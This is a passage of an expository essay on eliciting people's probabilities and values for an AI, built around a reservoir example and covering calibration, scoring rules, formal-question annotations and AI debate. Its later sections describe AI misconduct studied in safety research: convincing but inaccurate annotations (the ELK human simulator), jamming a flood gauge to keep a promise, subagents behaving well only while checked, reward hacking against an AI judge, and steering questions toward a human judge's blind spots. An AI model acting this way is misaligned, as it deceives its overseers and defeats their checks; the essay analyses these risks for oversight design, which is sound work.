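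Experience in a field is not enough to make people well calibrated. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) studied more than 1,500 patients with coughs. Only about one in five of the patients whom doctors considered almost 90 percent likely to have pneumonia had it. American weather forecasters, however, were already very well calibrated about rain in the 1970s. They make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, so they get unusually good practice. Less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning also improved accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament by 6 to 11 percent (Chang et al., 2016).

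The reservoir manager may therefore be well calibrated about tomorrow's inflow and badly calibrated about a once-in-a-century flood.

People also break the basic rules of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

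In another of their examples, closer to the reservoir, some people estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake when they judged a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union to be more likely if the question included a Russian invasion of Poland.

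Each person in the flood experiment answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. An AI that asked only the more detailed question would get an inflated answer with no sign that anything was wrong. Formal questions tend to be detailed, and explaining how a flood might happen could raise the manager's estimate just by making the flood easier to imagine.

Researchers disagree about how much of the conjunction fallacy is an error in reasoning. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have argued that some of it comes from misunderstanding the question, because people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or don't use "probable" in its mathematical sense. Wording makes a big difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents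 gave a higher number for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent did.

### What people mean by "likely"

*Methods to Effectively Communicate Verbal Probability Expressions in Human-AI Teams* (Fleiner and Vennekens, 2025) describes a "preference paradox" in which people typically like to receive probabilities as numbers but often prefer to express their own in words. But the words have no fixed meaning. In the 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked the team behind a report what probability they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

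An organisation can publish a table of official meanings for probability words. In the European Food Safety Authority's table, "unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent, "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 percent, and "likely" means 66 to 90 percent. Even if everyone followed the table, the words would be too coarse for the reservoir decision. The worried manager switches from holding to releasing at a storm probability of 50 percent, and "about as likely as not" covers both sides of that threshold. The calm manager switches at 20 percent, which falls within the range for "unlikely".

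Fleiner and Vennekens report that readers don't make effective use of tables that match words to numbers, so a writer should always print the number next to the word. They add that few of these tables have been empirically validated. They propose that a person and an AI develop a personal table together. Both use words at first, then the AI starts to use numbers, and eventually the person may too.

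The AI also can't safely rely on its own sense of what words like "likely" mean. Fleiner and Vennekens describe one study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave estimates similar to people's for only 5 of 17 expressions. In another study, GPT-4 was about as good as people at guessing the intended meaning. Newer models may do better on average, but if two managers mean different things by "likely", no single definition will be right for both.

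### Scoring rules

Even a manager with a clear probability in mind might round it, play it down to seem calm, or exaggerate it to be on the safe side. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this by giving people the best expected score when they report what they believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one, the quadratic score, in 1950.

Suppose the manager believes the storm has probability p and reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the storm comes and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty, according to the manager's own belief, is

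p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The manager has no control over the last term. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the truthful report is the best one. This doesn't hold for every score that looks reasonable. If the penalty is simply the distance between the report and the outcome, 1 − q or q, a manager who believes 0.4 should report 0:

| Reported probability | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected distance penalty |
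|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 (the truth) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The quadratic score gives people only a weak reason to be careful, since rounding 0.4 up to 0.5 lowers the expected score by just 0.01. It makes people honest only if they care about nothing but the expected score, and even then it doesn't make them well calibrated. The manager also cares about the reservoir, so if they have already decided they want the gates open, they might accept a small penalty for overstating the risk of a storm.

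The AI also needs an outcome to score an answer. It can score a forecast for tomorrow, but not the manager's belief about what would have happened under a policy nobody adopted. It can't score r either, because there is no outcome to compare it with. An experimenter can encourage honest answers about values by carrying out one of the choices a person says they would make, but shouldn't do this if it would mean causing a flood.

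### Methods for eliciting expert judgement

Engineers and regulators often need numbers for things nobody has measured, and they have developed protocols for getting them from experts. One of the most widely used is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which dates from 2008. A facilitator helps each expert state a probability distribution instead of a single number. With the quartile method, an expert estimating a water level first names a level that the water is equally likely to be above or below, then divides each half the same way. With the roulette method, the expert places chips on ranges of values. If 8 of 20 chips are on 12 to 13 metres, that range gets a probability of 40 percent. This lets experts express a belief with two peaks, such as one for each possible path of a storm.

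In a SHELF workshop, the experts first give their judgements separately, so that one confident expert doesn't sway everyone else's. They then compare and discuss their judgements, and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, tests experts by asking them calibration questions along with the questions of interest. The calibration questions are in the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or will soon learn them. For each one, the experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, about 90 percent of the true values will lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Each expert's weight is a score for how well the true values fit the stated percentiles, multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are. Experts with very poor calibration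 can get a weight of zero.

Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 applications of this method. They set the weights with some of the calibration questions and checked the results on the others. Weighting experts by performance scored higher than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33, on an index that combines statistical accuracy and informativeness. The advantage came from informativeness, since the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less statistically accurate on the held-out questions. There is less evidence of this kind for SHELF, which doesn't require calibration questions.

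Much of the benefit of these methods comes from having several experts, and the AI has only one manager to ask. It can still use Cooke's calibration questions. If the manager's 90 percent ranges for next week's inflow contain the true value only half the time, the AI can widen them. It is harder to tell whether the same correction applies to rare floods, because calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

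### Putting a number on a value

The evidence about values is more troubling, because there is no outcome to show that the person was wrong. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found one of the most stubborn problems in 1971. They used pairs of bets like these:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

When two bets are both worth about $3.85 on average, many people choose the safer one but put a higher price on the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect would disappear with real money and better controls. It didn't, and real money seemed to make it slightly more common.

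A later explanation is that people asked to name a price pay more attention to the prizes, which are also in dollars. If something similar happens at the reservoir, a manager might choose to release water rather than take a gamble, and then give the gamble a higher value. The AI would have two conflicting answers about r and could not tell from them alone which to believe.

The standard gamble has a more predictable bias. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices of 25 graduate students, in which a chance p of the better prize gets the weight

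w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

Suppose both reservoir managers weigh chances so that a 95 percent chance counts as only 0.79. A manager who values releasing at r will be indifferent when the weighted chance, w(p), equals r, but the AI will take p itself as the manager's value for releasing.

| | Calm manager | Worried manager |
|---|---|---|
| True value of RELEASE | 0.80 | 0.50 |
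| Value the AI would infer | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The calm manager thinks holding is worth 0.9 before the warning, so an AI that took 0.95 at face value would release the water right away, against the manager's judgement. The error also means that the gamble with a 65 percent chance of a full reservoir no longer reliably distinguishes the two managers, as it was meant to. The worried manager now treats that chance as 0.503, barely more than the 0.5 they give to releasing, so their answer would be close to random.

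In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed correcting such distortions with a formula of this kind. That should be better than ignoring them, but people's weights vary a lot around the average, so the AI would have to learn each person's weights as well as their values. The correction also assumes that the weighting is a mistake, and a manager who insists that certainty is worth giving something up for might disagree.

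Answers can also depend on earlier questions. David Moore (2002) described a 1997 Gallup poll that asked about 1,000 respondents whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Fifty percent called Clinton honest when he came first, and 57 percent when he came second. For Gore, the figure was 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing the answers for whoever came first, but 3 points when comparing the answers for whoever came second.

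Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) examined question-order effects in 70 national surveys and two experiments. In nearly all of them, the share of people who said "yes" to one question and "no" to the other was about the same in both orders. In the Clinton and Gore poll, it was about 22 percent either way. They had derived this equality from a model in which answering one question changes the state from which a person answers the next. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory but does not assume quantum physics in the brain. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder showed in 2018 that models with ordinary probabilities can produce the same pattern.

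The equality would be a useful check for an AI, but it may not hold for annotated questions. It failed for a pair of questions about two baseball players, where the interviewers supplied some background information with each question, and annotations would supply information with every question.

### Do people have these values already?

Slovic concluded from decades of such results that people often construct their preferences when asked, instead of recalling them, so the wording, the scale and the previous question help shape those preferences. For example, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various products, and then had them bid. Students with numbers in the top fifth bid $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth bid $16. Most students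 still offered more for the better of two similar products, so they were consistent about which was better even though the overall level of their bids was arbitrary. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have found much weaker effects.

Plott defended the opposite view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are, and that the anomalies come from asking beginners. Cox and Grether (1996) provided some support, finding that the usual preference reversals largely disappeared after about five rounds when people priced bets in repeated auctions. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience could also produce reversals in the opposite direction. This is a problem for Plott's view, because the market seems to have shaped the prices people gave and not just revealed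 what they wanted.

If different reasonable ways of asking lead to the same answer once a person has had time to learn, it hardly matters in practice whether the preference was there at the beginning. Otherwise, the AI's hypotheses about the manager are incomplete. In those hypotheses, r has a fixed value that the answers reveal, but the choice of questions partly determines that value.

A view in between seems most plausible. No way of asking will make the manager prefer a flood to a full reservoir, but the manager may never have considered whether releasing is worth 0.7 or 0.8. People may not have an answer ready even when labelling. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* cites experiments in which people declined to label difficult items until they had seen enough of them to decide. It proves that a learner can still succeed with such people, though the number of extra queries it needs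 depends on when they become able to decide. People can easily get the practice that Plott thinks they need with films or keyboards, but a reservoir manager may see one severe flood in a career, or none.

### Design rules

An interface should ask about particular cases where it can, and about general rules only when it needs them. When the manager has to check a rule, asking "Is this right?" encourages the answer yes. Siu and colleagues suggest showing several rules and asking which one is valid, and adding examples of the behaviour each rule allows. Both suggestions fit the evidence, but Siu and colleagues present them as ideas to test.

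The interface should ask for probabilities as numbers, preferably as counts ("in how many of 100 weeks like this one?"), and put a number next to any word it uses for a probability. It should also ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known, to help judge how far to trust the manager's other answers.

When asking about values, the AI should ask in more than one way and vary the order. If one method gives an r of 0.7 and another gives 0.85, the AI should keep the whole range and check whether the difference matters. The difference doesn't matter for the calm manager before the warning, because holding is better for any r below 0.9. After the warning, holding is worth 0.818, which falls between the two estimates, so the AI would have to find out more.

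This evidence does not support some shortcuts. Putting a formula into English did not make people significantly better at checking it. Knowing the subject did not stop people from being confidently wrong, so the AI can't use a person's confidence to pick out the correct answers. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to be honest, but it didn't get rid of preference reversals. Nothing here suggests that a person could directly answer the question about a year of reservoir management.

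## Explaining a formal question in plain language

In Dialogic RL, each formal question comes with an annotation that explains it in plain language. The user first accepts, rejects or grades the annotation. They then answer the question if the annotation is accurate and they are able to answer.

### One question with two annotations

Suppose that lowering the reservoir takes six hours and that a flood warning expires after a day. The AI would like to keep the reservoir full and lower it only when a warning arrives, so it needs to know whether the manager expects warnings to come early enough. It writes this question:

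`P(∀t ≤ 87600: flood_start(t) → ∃s (t − 24 ≤ s ≤ t − 6 ∧ warning(s)))`

A good annotation might be "How likely is it that every flood in the next ten years will have a warning between 6 and 24 hours before it starts? A warning at 8 a.m. counts for a flood that starts at 6 p.m., but not for one that starts at 10 a.m."

The manager accepts this. They expect two floods in the next ten years and think each has an independent 60 percent chance of coming with such a warning. Their answer is therefore 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Given this answer, the AI decides not to rely on warnings.

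Suppose the AI writes this instead: "How likely is it that every flood in the next ten years will have a warning in the 24 hours before it starts? A warning at 8 a.m. counts for a flood that starts at 6 p.m. A single flood without such a warning would make this false."

The six-hour minimum is missing. Both examples are correct, but they are cases where the minimum makes no difference:

| When the warning comes | Formula | Faulty annotation |
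|---|---|---|
| 10 hours before the flood | Early enough | Early enough |
| 2 hours before the flood | Too late | Early enough |
| Never | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

The manager thinks each flood has a 95 percent chance of a warning at some point in the day before, so they accept the annotation and answer 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. This truthfully answers the question they read, but the AI records it as the answer to the formula, keeps the reservoir full and waits for warnings. Based on the manager's beliefs, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one flood will come too soon after its warning, or without one.

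The manager could catch the mistake only by comparing the annotation with the formula, and few people read formulas well enough to do that. When people accept an annotation, it mostly shows that the annotation is clear and sounds sensible. Grades have the same problem if the people giving them can't check accuracy, and Kosoy doesn't specify how the AI should use the grades.

### Building a shared vocabulary

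Annotations would become too long to be practical if each one had to explain everything from the beginning, so Kosoy wants the AI and the user to build a new language together. The AI defines a concept in F and explains it in ordinary words. Once the user understands it, both can use it to define more complicated concepts.

At the reservoir, the AI could first define a timely warning:

`timely(t) := ∃s (t − 24 ≤ s ≤ t − 6 ∧ warning(s))`

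Once the manager has accepted an explanation of this definition, the original question can be shortened to `P(∀t ≤ 87600: flood_start(t) → timely(t))`, or "How likely is it that every flood in the next ten years will have a timely warning?" The next layer might define a well-warned year as one in which every flood has a timely warning. A later question could then compare two forecasting services by how many well-warned years each would provide.

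Mistakes spread upwards through these layers. If the manager learned "timely" from the faulty annotation, they will misunderstand every later question that uses the word, even if the AI explains the rest of each question perfectly. But the manager has to check each concept only once, so they can spend more time on it.

Some concepts are easier to show than to define. The manager may know which releases the farms downstream can cope with, but be unable to write down a rule. Kosoy allows the AI to learn such a concept from labelled examples, provided it generalises using a fairly restricted set of possible rules. For example, she says the set should exclude rules that contain subagents, which are processes with goals of their own.

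The danger is that a rich enough set of rules includes some that match every example but give wrong labels in other cases. Suppose the manager labels releases of 200 and 300 cubic metres per second as acceptable and a release of 500 as too much. If the AI may consider only rules of the form "acceptable below some limit", the limit must be between 300 and 500, so the AI is unsure only about releases in that range. If it may consider any computer program, the candidates include one that gives these three labels now but approves every release from next March onward. A program that contains a subagent could give the right labels while the manager is checking, then choose later labels to serve the subagent's own ends.

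The restriction is too narrow if the farms can cope with less water once the fields are planted, because then no single limit is correct and the AI needs a larger set of rules. Kosoy leaves open how large the set can safely be.

### How often translations go wrong

An AI may also write a wrong annotation by accident. Researchers have mostly measured translation in the opposite direction, from ordinary language into a formal language such as temporal logic or Lean, which lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A program can easily check whether the result is grammatical, but that check catches few errors of meaning.

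*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lean accepts three versions of the statement as grammatical. One is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes it false. The third swaps "there is a point" and "for every point", so it means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because both can be the same point. A computer can prove this version, so a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

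*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator into temporal logic. Of its formulas, 93.7 percent were grammatical, but only 27.8 percent had the intended meaning. Further automatic checks tested whether each formula could be satisfied and whether it was not trivial. About 86 percent of the formulas passed all the checks, so at least two-thirds of those that passed did not have the intended meaning. The general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, but they date from 2024.

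Current models are much better, at least at translating mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether Lean statements meant the same as the originals. It accepted 83 percent of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of those it had made itself in a single attempt. The study also used a second AI judge from a different company. A later review examined translations that were grammatical but failed the judges' test. For six of the seven systems that translated in a single attempt, 78 to 100 percent of these contained real errors. So when AI judges reject a translation, they are usually right, but these figures don't show how many errors the judges missed.

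Words that refer to particular things are harder to translate than logical structure. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time in three test settings. When the terms also had to refer to the right objects or events, accuracy fell to 74 percent for traffic lights, 59 percent for search and rescue, and 39 percent for a warehouse. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports the same weakness in several other systems. At the reservoir, a translator could translate "every", "before" and "24 hours" correctly and still connect "warning" to the dam's low-battery alarm.

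Annotations need translation out of formal language, which may be easier than translation into it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that converts students' written proofs into Lean and back into ordinary language. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Only four of these 40 errors involved a mistake in translating from Lean back into ordinary language. But a step in a student's proof is much simpler than a question about a year of reservoir management.

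One obvious safeguard is to have a second AI translate the annotation back into F and check that the result matches the original formula. The difference between correct and incorrect steps suggests that this check may be unreliable. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and *LeanSide* fixed it without flagging the change to get a valid Lean statement, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Similarly, in an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof and asked for the same argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof of its own.

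A back-translator with this habit could hide the error in the reservoir question. If it knew that lowering the water takes six hours, it might put the missing minimum back into the formula. The formulas would then match even though the manager had read the wrong question. The back-translator should therefore know as little as possible about what the first AI was trying to ask.

### Knowing the truth and reporting what people believe

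An AI that learns from people's approval may write convincing annotations instead of accurate ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake can look just as good as one that protects it. The AI must represent the swap internally, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show, but people can't see the swap in the video.

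The natural solution is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide the right answers only in cases they understand, so the training has to use those cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that two ways of answering would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the AI knows into human concepts. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever people are right, but when a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people made any mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

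An AI can likewise get its annotations accepted either by explaining what the formula means or by predicting what explanation the user will accept. The manager accepted both annotations of the flood question, so acceptance gave the AI no reason to prefer the accurate one. If the shorter, faulty annotation also got a better grade for being easy to read, the AI would have a reason to prefer it.

One advantage of annotations over the diamond is that the formula can be inspected. A simple program can check whether a warning two hours before a flood satisfies the formula, but not what its terms refer to. In the AI's world model, `flood_start` might refer to water reaching the fields or to the gauge rising above 12 metres. These happen together as long as the gauge works, so examples from ordinary floods won't distinguish them. An AI that used the gauge reading could promise the manager that there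 would be no floods and keep its promise by jamming the gauge. Transparency research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI systems, would help here, and Kosoy sees strong connections between it and designing annotations.

Christiano and colleagues consider having a person secretly operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. A system that only simulates the observer would get these cases wrong. But a system could simulate an extremely thorough observer, who thinks of every trick a human operator might try. This system would match all the labels and still miss tricks no human could think of. They also argue that debate would not solve the problem, even if every other known objection to debate were answered.

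The idea of deliberate deception is still useful for an interface. The AI's developers could occasionally insert annotations they know to be wrong and count how many the manager accepts. This would measure one of the two error rates that determine the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which assume that the human does the checking. The guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a false annotation has a 30 percent chance of passing each check, it will pass five independent checks only about once in 400 attempts, but the four extra checks add no protection if the manager overlooks the same thing every time.

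### Arguing against the annotation

Kosoy proposes debate as a defence against deceitful annotations. The AI writes a second text that tries to refute its own annotation, and the user reads both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Kosoy suggests that debate might have a Bayesian justification. If arguments are pieces of evidence, a one-sided argument is a biased selection of evidence, and the opposing argument can supply the evidence it leaves out.

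A good refutation of the faulty annotation would be short: "If a flood starts two hours after a warning, the warning is early enough under the annotation but not under the formula." The manager can check the first half by reading the annotation, and a program can check the second, so nobody has to understand the whole formula. People are also better at judging one case than a general rule.

An annotation without a refutation resembles what debate researchers call consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared consultancy with debate in a study of 507 people. Participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with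 a false one. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants were right 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while people became more confident.

This supports including a refutation, but after the debate people were still only slightly more accurate than chance (50 percent). The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, but a manager with a private AI has no panel to consult. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 reached 70.1 percent accuracy.

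Debaters can also win people over for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In most of the debates, one side padded its speeches, used jargon or fallacies, or tried to make an early impression stick. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. No trick had a statistically significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues had also selected debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may do less harm. Still, an annotation of a formal question could easily contain jargon.

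Experiments with AI judges give some clues about when a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Longer exchanges helped almost no more than a single critique. For annotations, this suggests asking for one concrete counterexample that the user can easily check.

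Training a critic to win arguments brings further problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding the rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. But in early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, even against correct solutions, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for explanation. A critic trained to win could similarly persuade a manager to reject a good annotation.

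### Judges who make systematic mistakes

A main difficulty in theoretical work on debate is that a dishonest debater may make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives rules that prevent this for claims that can be divided into parts so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of claim. Under these rules, one debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, Bob, either picks one of these to dispute or objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors.

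In their example, Alice argues that most of the papers in a field support some assumption. If she says two-thirds do but there is no majority, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be false examples, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her each time he picks one of those papers at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false example would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object that a claim is this hard to check, and Alice then loses.

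By this standard, the claim that an annotation is accurate is very sensitive, because one missing condition can make it false. Leaving out the six-hour minimum moved the manager's answer from 0.36 to 0.90. If a question had a thousand conditions and Bob didn't know which one the annotation got wrong, a random check would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the error. He may well know, since the same AI writes the annotation and attacks it. If he doesn't, short questions built from well-checked concepts give him a much better chance of finding it.

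These rules also assume that the person's judgements at the end of the debate are correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random mistakes should average out during training, but that systematic ones, such as those caused by cognitive biases, won't. It is not clear how rare systematic mistakes would have to be for debate to be safe.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to tolerate some of the human judge's errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever answers he changes, so she can't win by relying on a few of the judge's mistakes.

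The difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. Suppose the manager misjudges 1 percent of ordinary annotations, and nearly all the mistakes involve phrases such as "within" and "at least". An AI that had learned what the manager accepts could ask mostly about time limits, and the manager would then be wrong far more than 1 percent of the time. The post acknowledges that debaters could steer towards unusual questions in this way.

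A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε without independent correct answers to compare against. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until debate stopped producing useful results and then lower it a little, which sets ε by usefulness rather than safety. The reader also worried that the human answers relevant to a dispute might be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could overrule them all, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

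A person can correctly judge an annotation to be accurate and still answer the question badly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can lead the judge to the right conclusion while the choice and framing of true evidence influence their later judgements. For example, an annotation of the flood question could explain the formula accurately using a vivid story about a flood that arrived without warning. The manager would be right to accept the annotation, but the story might make them think it less likely that every flood will have a timely warning. Because the annotation is accurate, a debate about its accuracy would not reveal this effect.

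## Choosing which question to ask

Even a perfectly annotated question can waste the manager's time. The AI can choose from endlessly many formal questions, and it must eventually stop asking and operate the gates. Kosoy reduced this problem to a small mathematical game, which she posted online in 2020 as an open problem and a starting point for the theory of Dialogic RL.

### The query game

The game has a set A of actions, a set Q of queries and a set N of annotations. In each round, the AI either takes an action, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game, or asks a query with an annotation of its choice. An annotated query can be:

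- good, which means that the AI gets the user's answer
- bad, which means that it gets no answer and the game goes on
- ugly, which means that the game ends with zero reward

A world specifies the reward for every action and whether each annotated query is good, bad or ugly. In symbols, the set of worlds is

W = [0, 1]^A × {good, bad, ugly}^(Q × N).

A hypothesis is a probability distribution over worlds, so it describes what a user might believe. One hypothesis, h\*, is what the user actually believes. The AI doesn't know which hypothesis is h\*, but it has a prior over the candidates. Each query refers to a quantity that depends on the world, and a good query returns the expected value of that quantity according to h\*.

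The reservoir fits this description. The expected rewards of HOLD and RELEASE are 1 − p and r, so the AI can learn both p and r by asking for them.

The AI should make few queries and do nearly as well, judged by the user's beliefs, as an AI that knew h\* from the start. Kosoy asked for assumptions under which some algorithm provably achieves this, and for proofs that no algorithm can beat certain limits. She suggested starting with limits that depend on the sizes of the sets.

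Some limits of this kind are easy to find. If the AI knows a good query for the expected reward of each action, it can ask one question per action and take the best action. That works for two actions, but it is useless if every possible policy for running the reservoir counts as an action, because there would be too many questions to ask. Annotations also make it harder to choose a question. Suppose there is only one useful query, with 100 possible annotations, and the AI knows that exactly one annotation is good but not which. It will need 50.5 attempts on average to find the good one if the other 99 are bad, and it shouldn't ask at all if they are ugly.

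The game doesn't account for users misunderstanding a question. A good query always returns the right number, whatever its annotation. In the flood example, a faulty annotation led the manager to say 0.90 instead of 0.36, and the AI carried on with the wrong number. None of the game's three outcomes covers this case. The game does allow questions about questions, as F does. A world specifies which annotated queries are good, so "How likely is it that you could answer this?" can also be a query.

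There doesn't seem to be a published solution to the full game, but researchers have studied several of its parts, mostly to recommend products or teach robots what people want.

### What an answer is worth

A question's value of information is the expected improvement in the AI's best decision from hearing the answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it for systems that recommend products. For each possible answer, the system calculates the expected utility of the item it would then recommend. It averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected utility of what it would recommend without asking. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* uses the same measure to choose which two actions a person should compare.

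Suppose the AI knows that the manager's p is either 0.1 or 0.4 and that r is either 0.5 or 0.8, and considers the four combinations equally likely. These are the best actions and their expected rewards:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | HOLD, 0.9 | HOLD, 0.9 |
| p = 0.4 | HOLD, 0.6 | RELEASE, 0.8 |

Without asking anything, the AI expects 0.75 from HOLD and 0.65 from RELEASE, so it holds. If it asks for p and hears 0.1, it holds and expects 0.9. If it hears 0.4, holding is worth only 0.6, so it releases and expects 0.65. The average of 0.9 and 0.65 is 0.775, so asking for p is worth 0.775 − 0.75 = 0.025. Asking for r instead is worth the same.

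| Plan | Expected reward | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0.750 | 0 |
| Ask for p | 0.775 | 1 |
| Ask for r | 0.775 | 1 |
| Ask for both | 0.800 | 2 |
| Ask for p, then for r only if p = 0.4 | 0.800 | 1.5 |
| Ask whether HOLD is better than RELEASE | 0.800 | 1 |

Once the AI hears that p is 0.1, it has no reason to ask for r, because holding is better whatever r is. The last plan needs only one question, but the manager has to compare the two actions without help.

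Many systems choose questions by information gain instead, which measures how much an answer reduces the AI's uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Asking for p or r gives one bit. Asking whether HOLD is better gives only 0.81 bits, because the AI already assigns "yes" a probability of 3/4. An AI that maximised information gain would therefore ask for p instead of the comparison, even though the comparison is worth twice as much. Vendrov and colleagues make the general criticism that, although information gain is often easier to compute, often only a little of the information matters for the decision.

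### Unanswered and ugly questions

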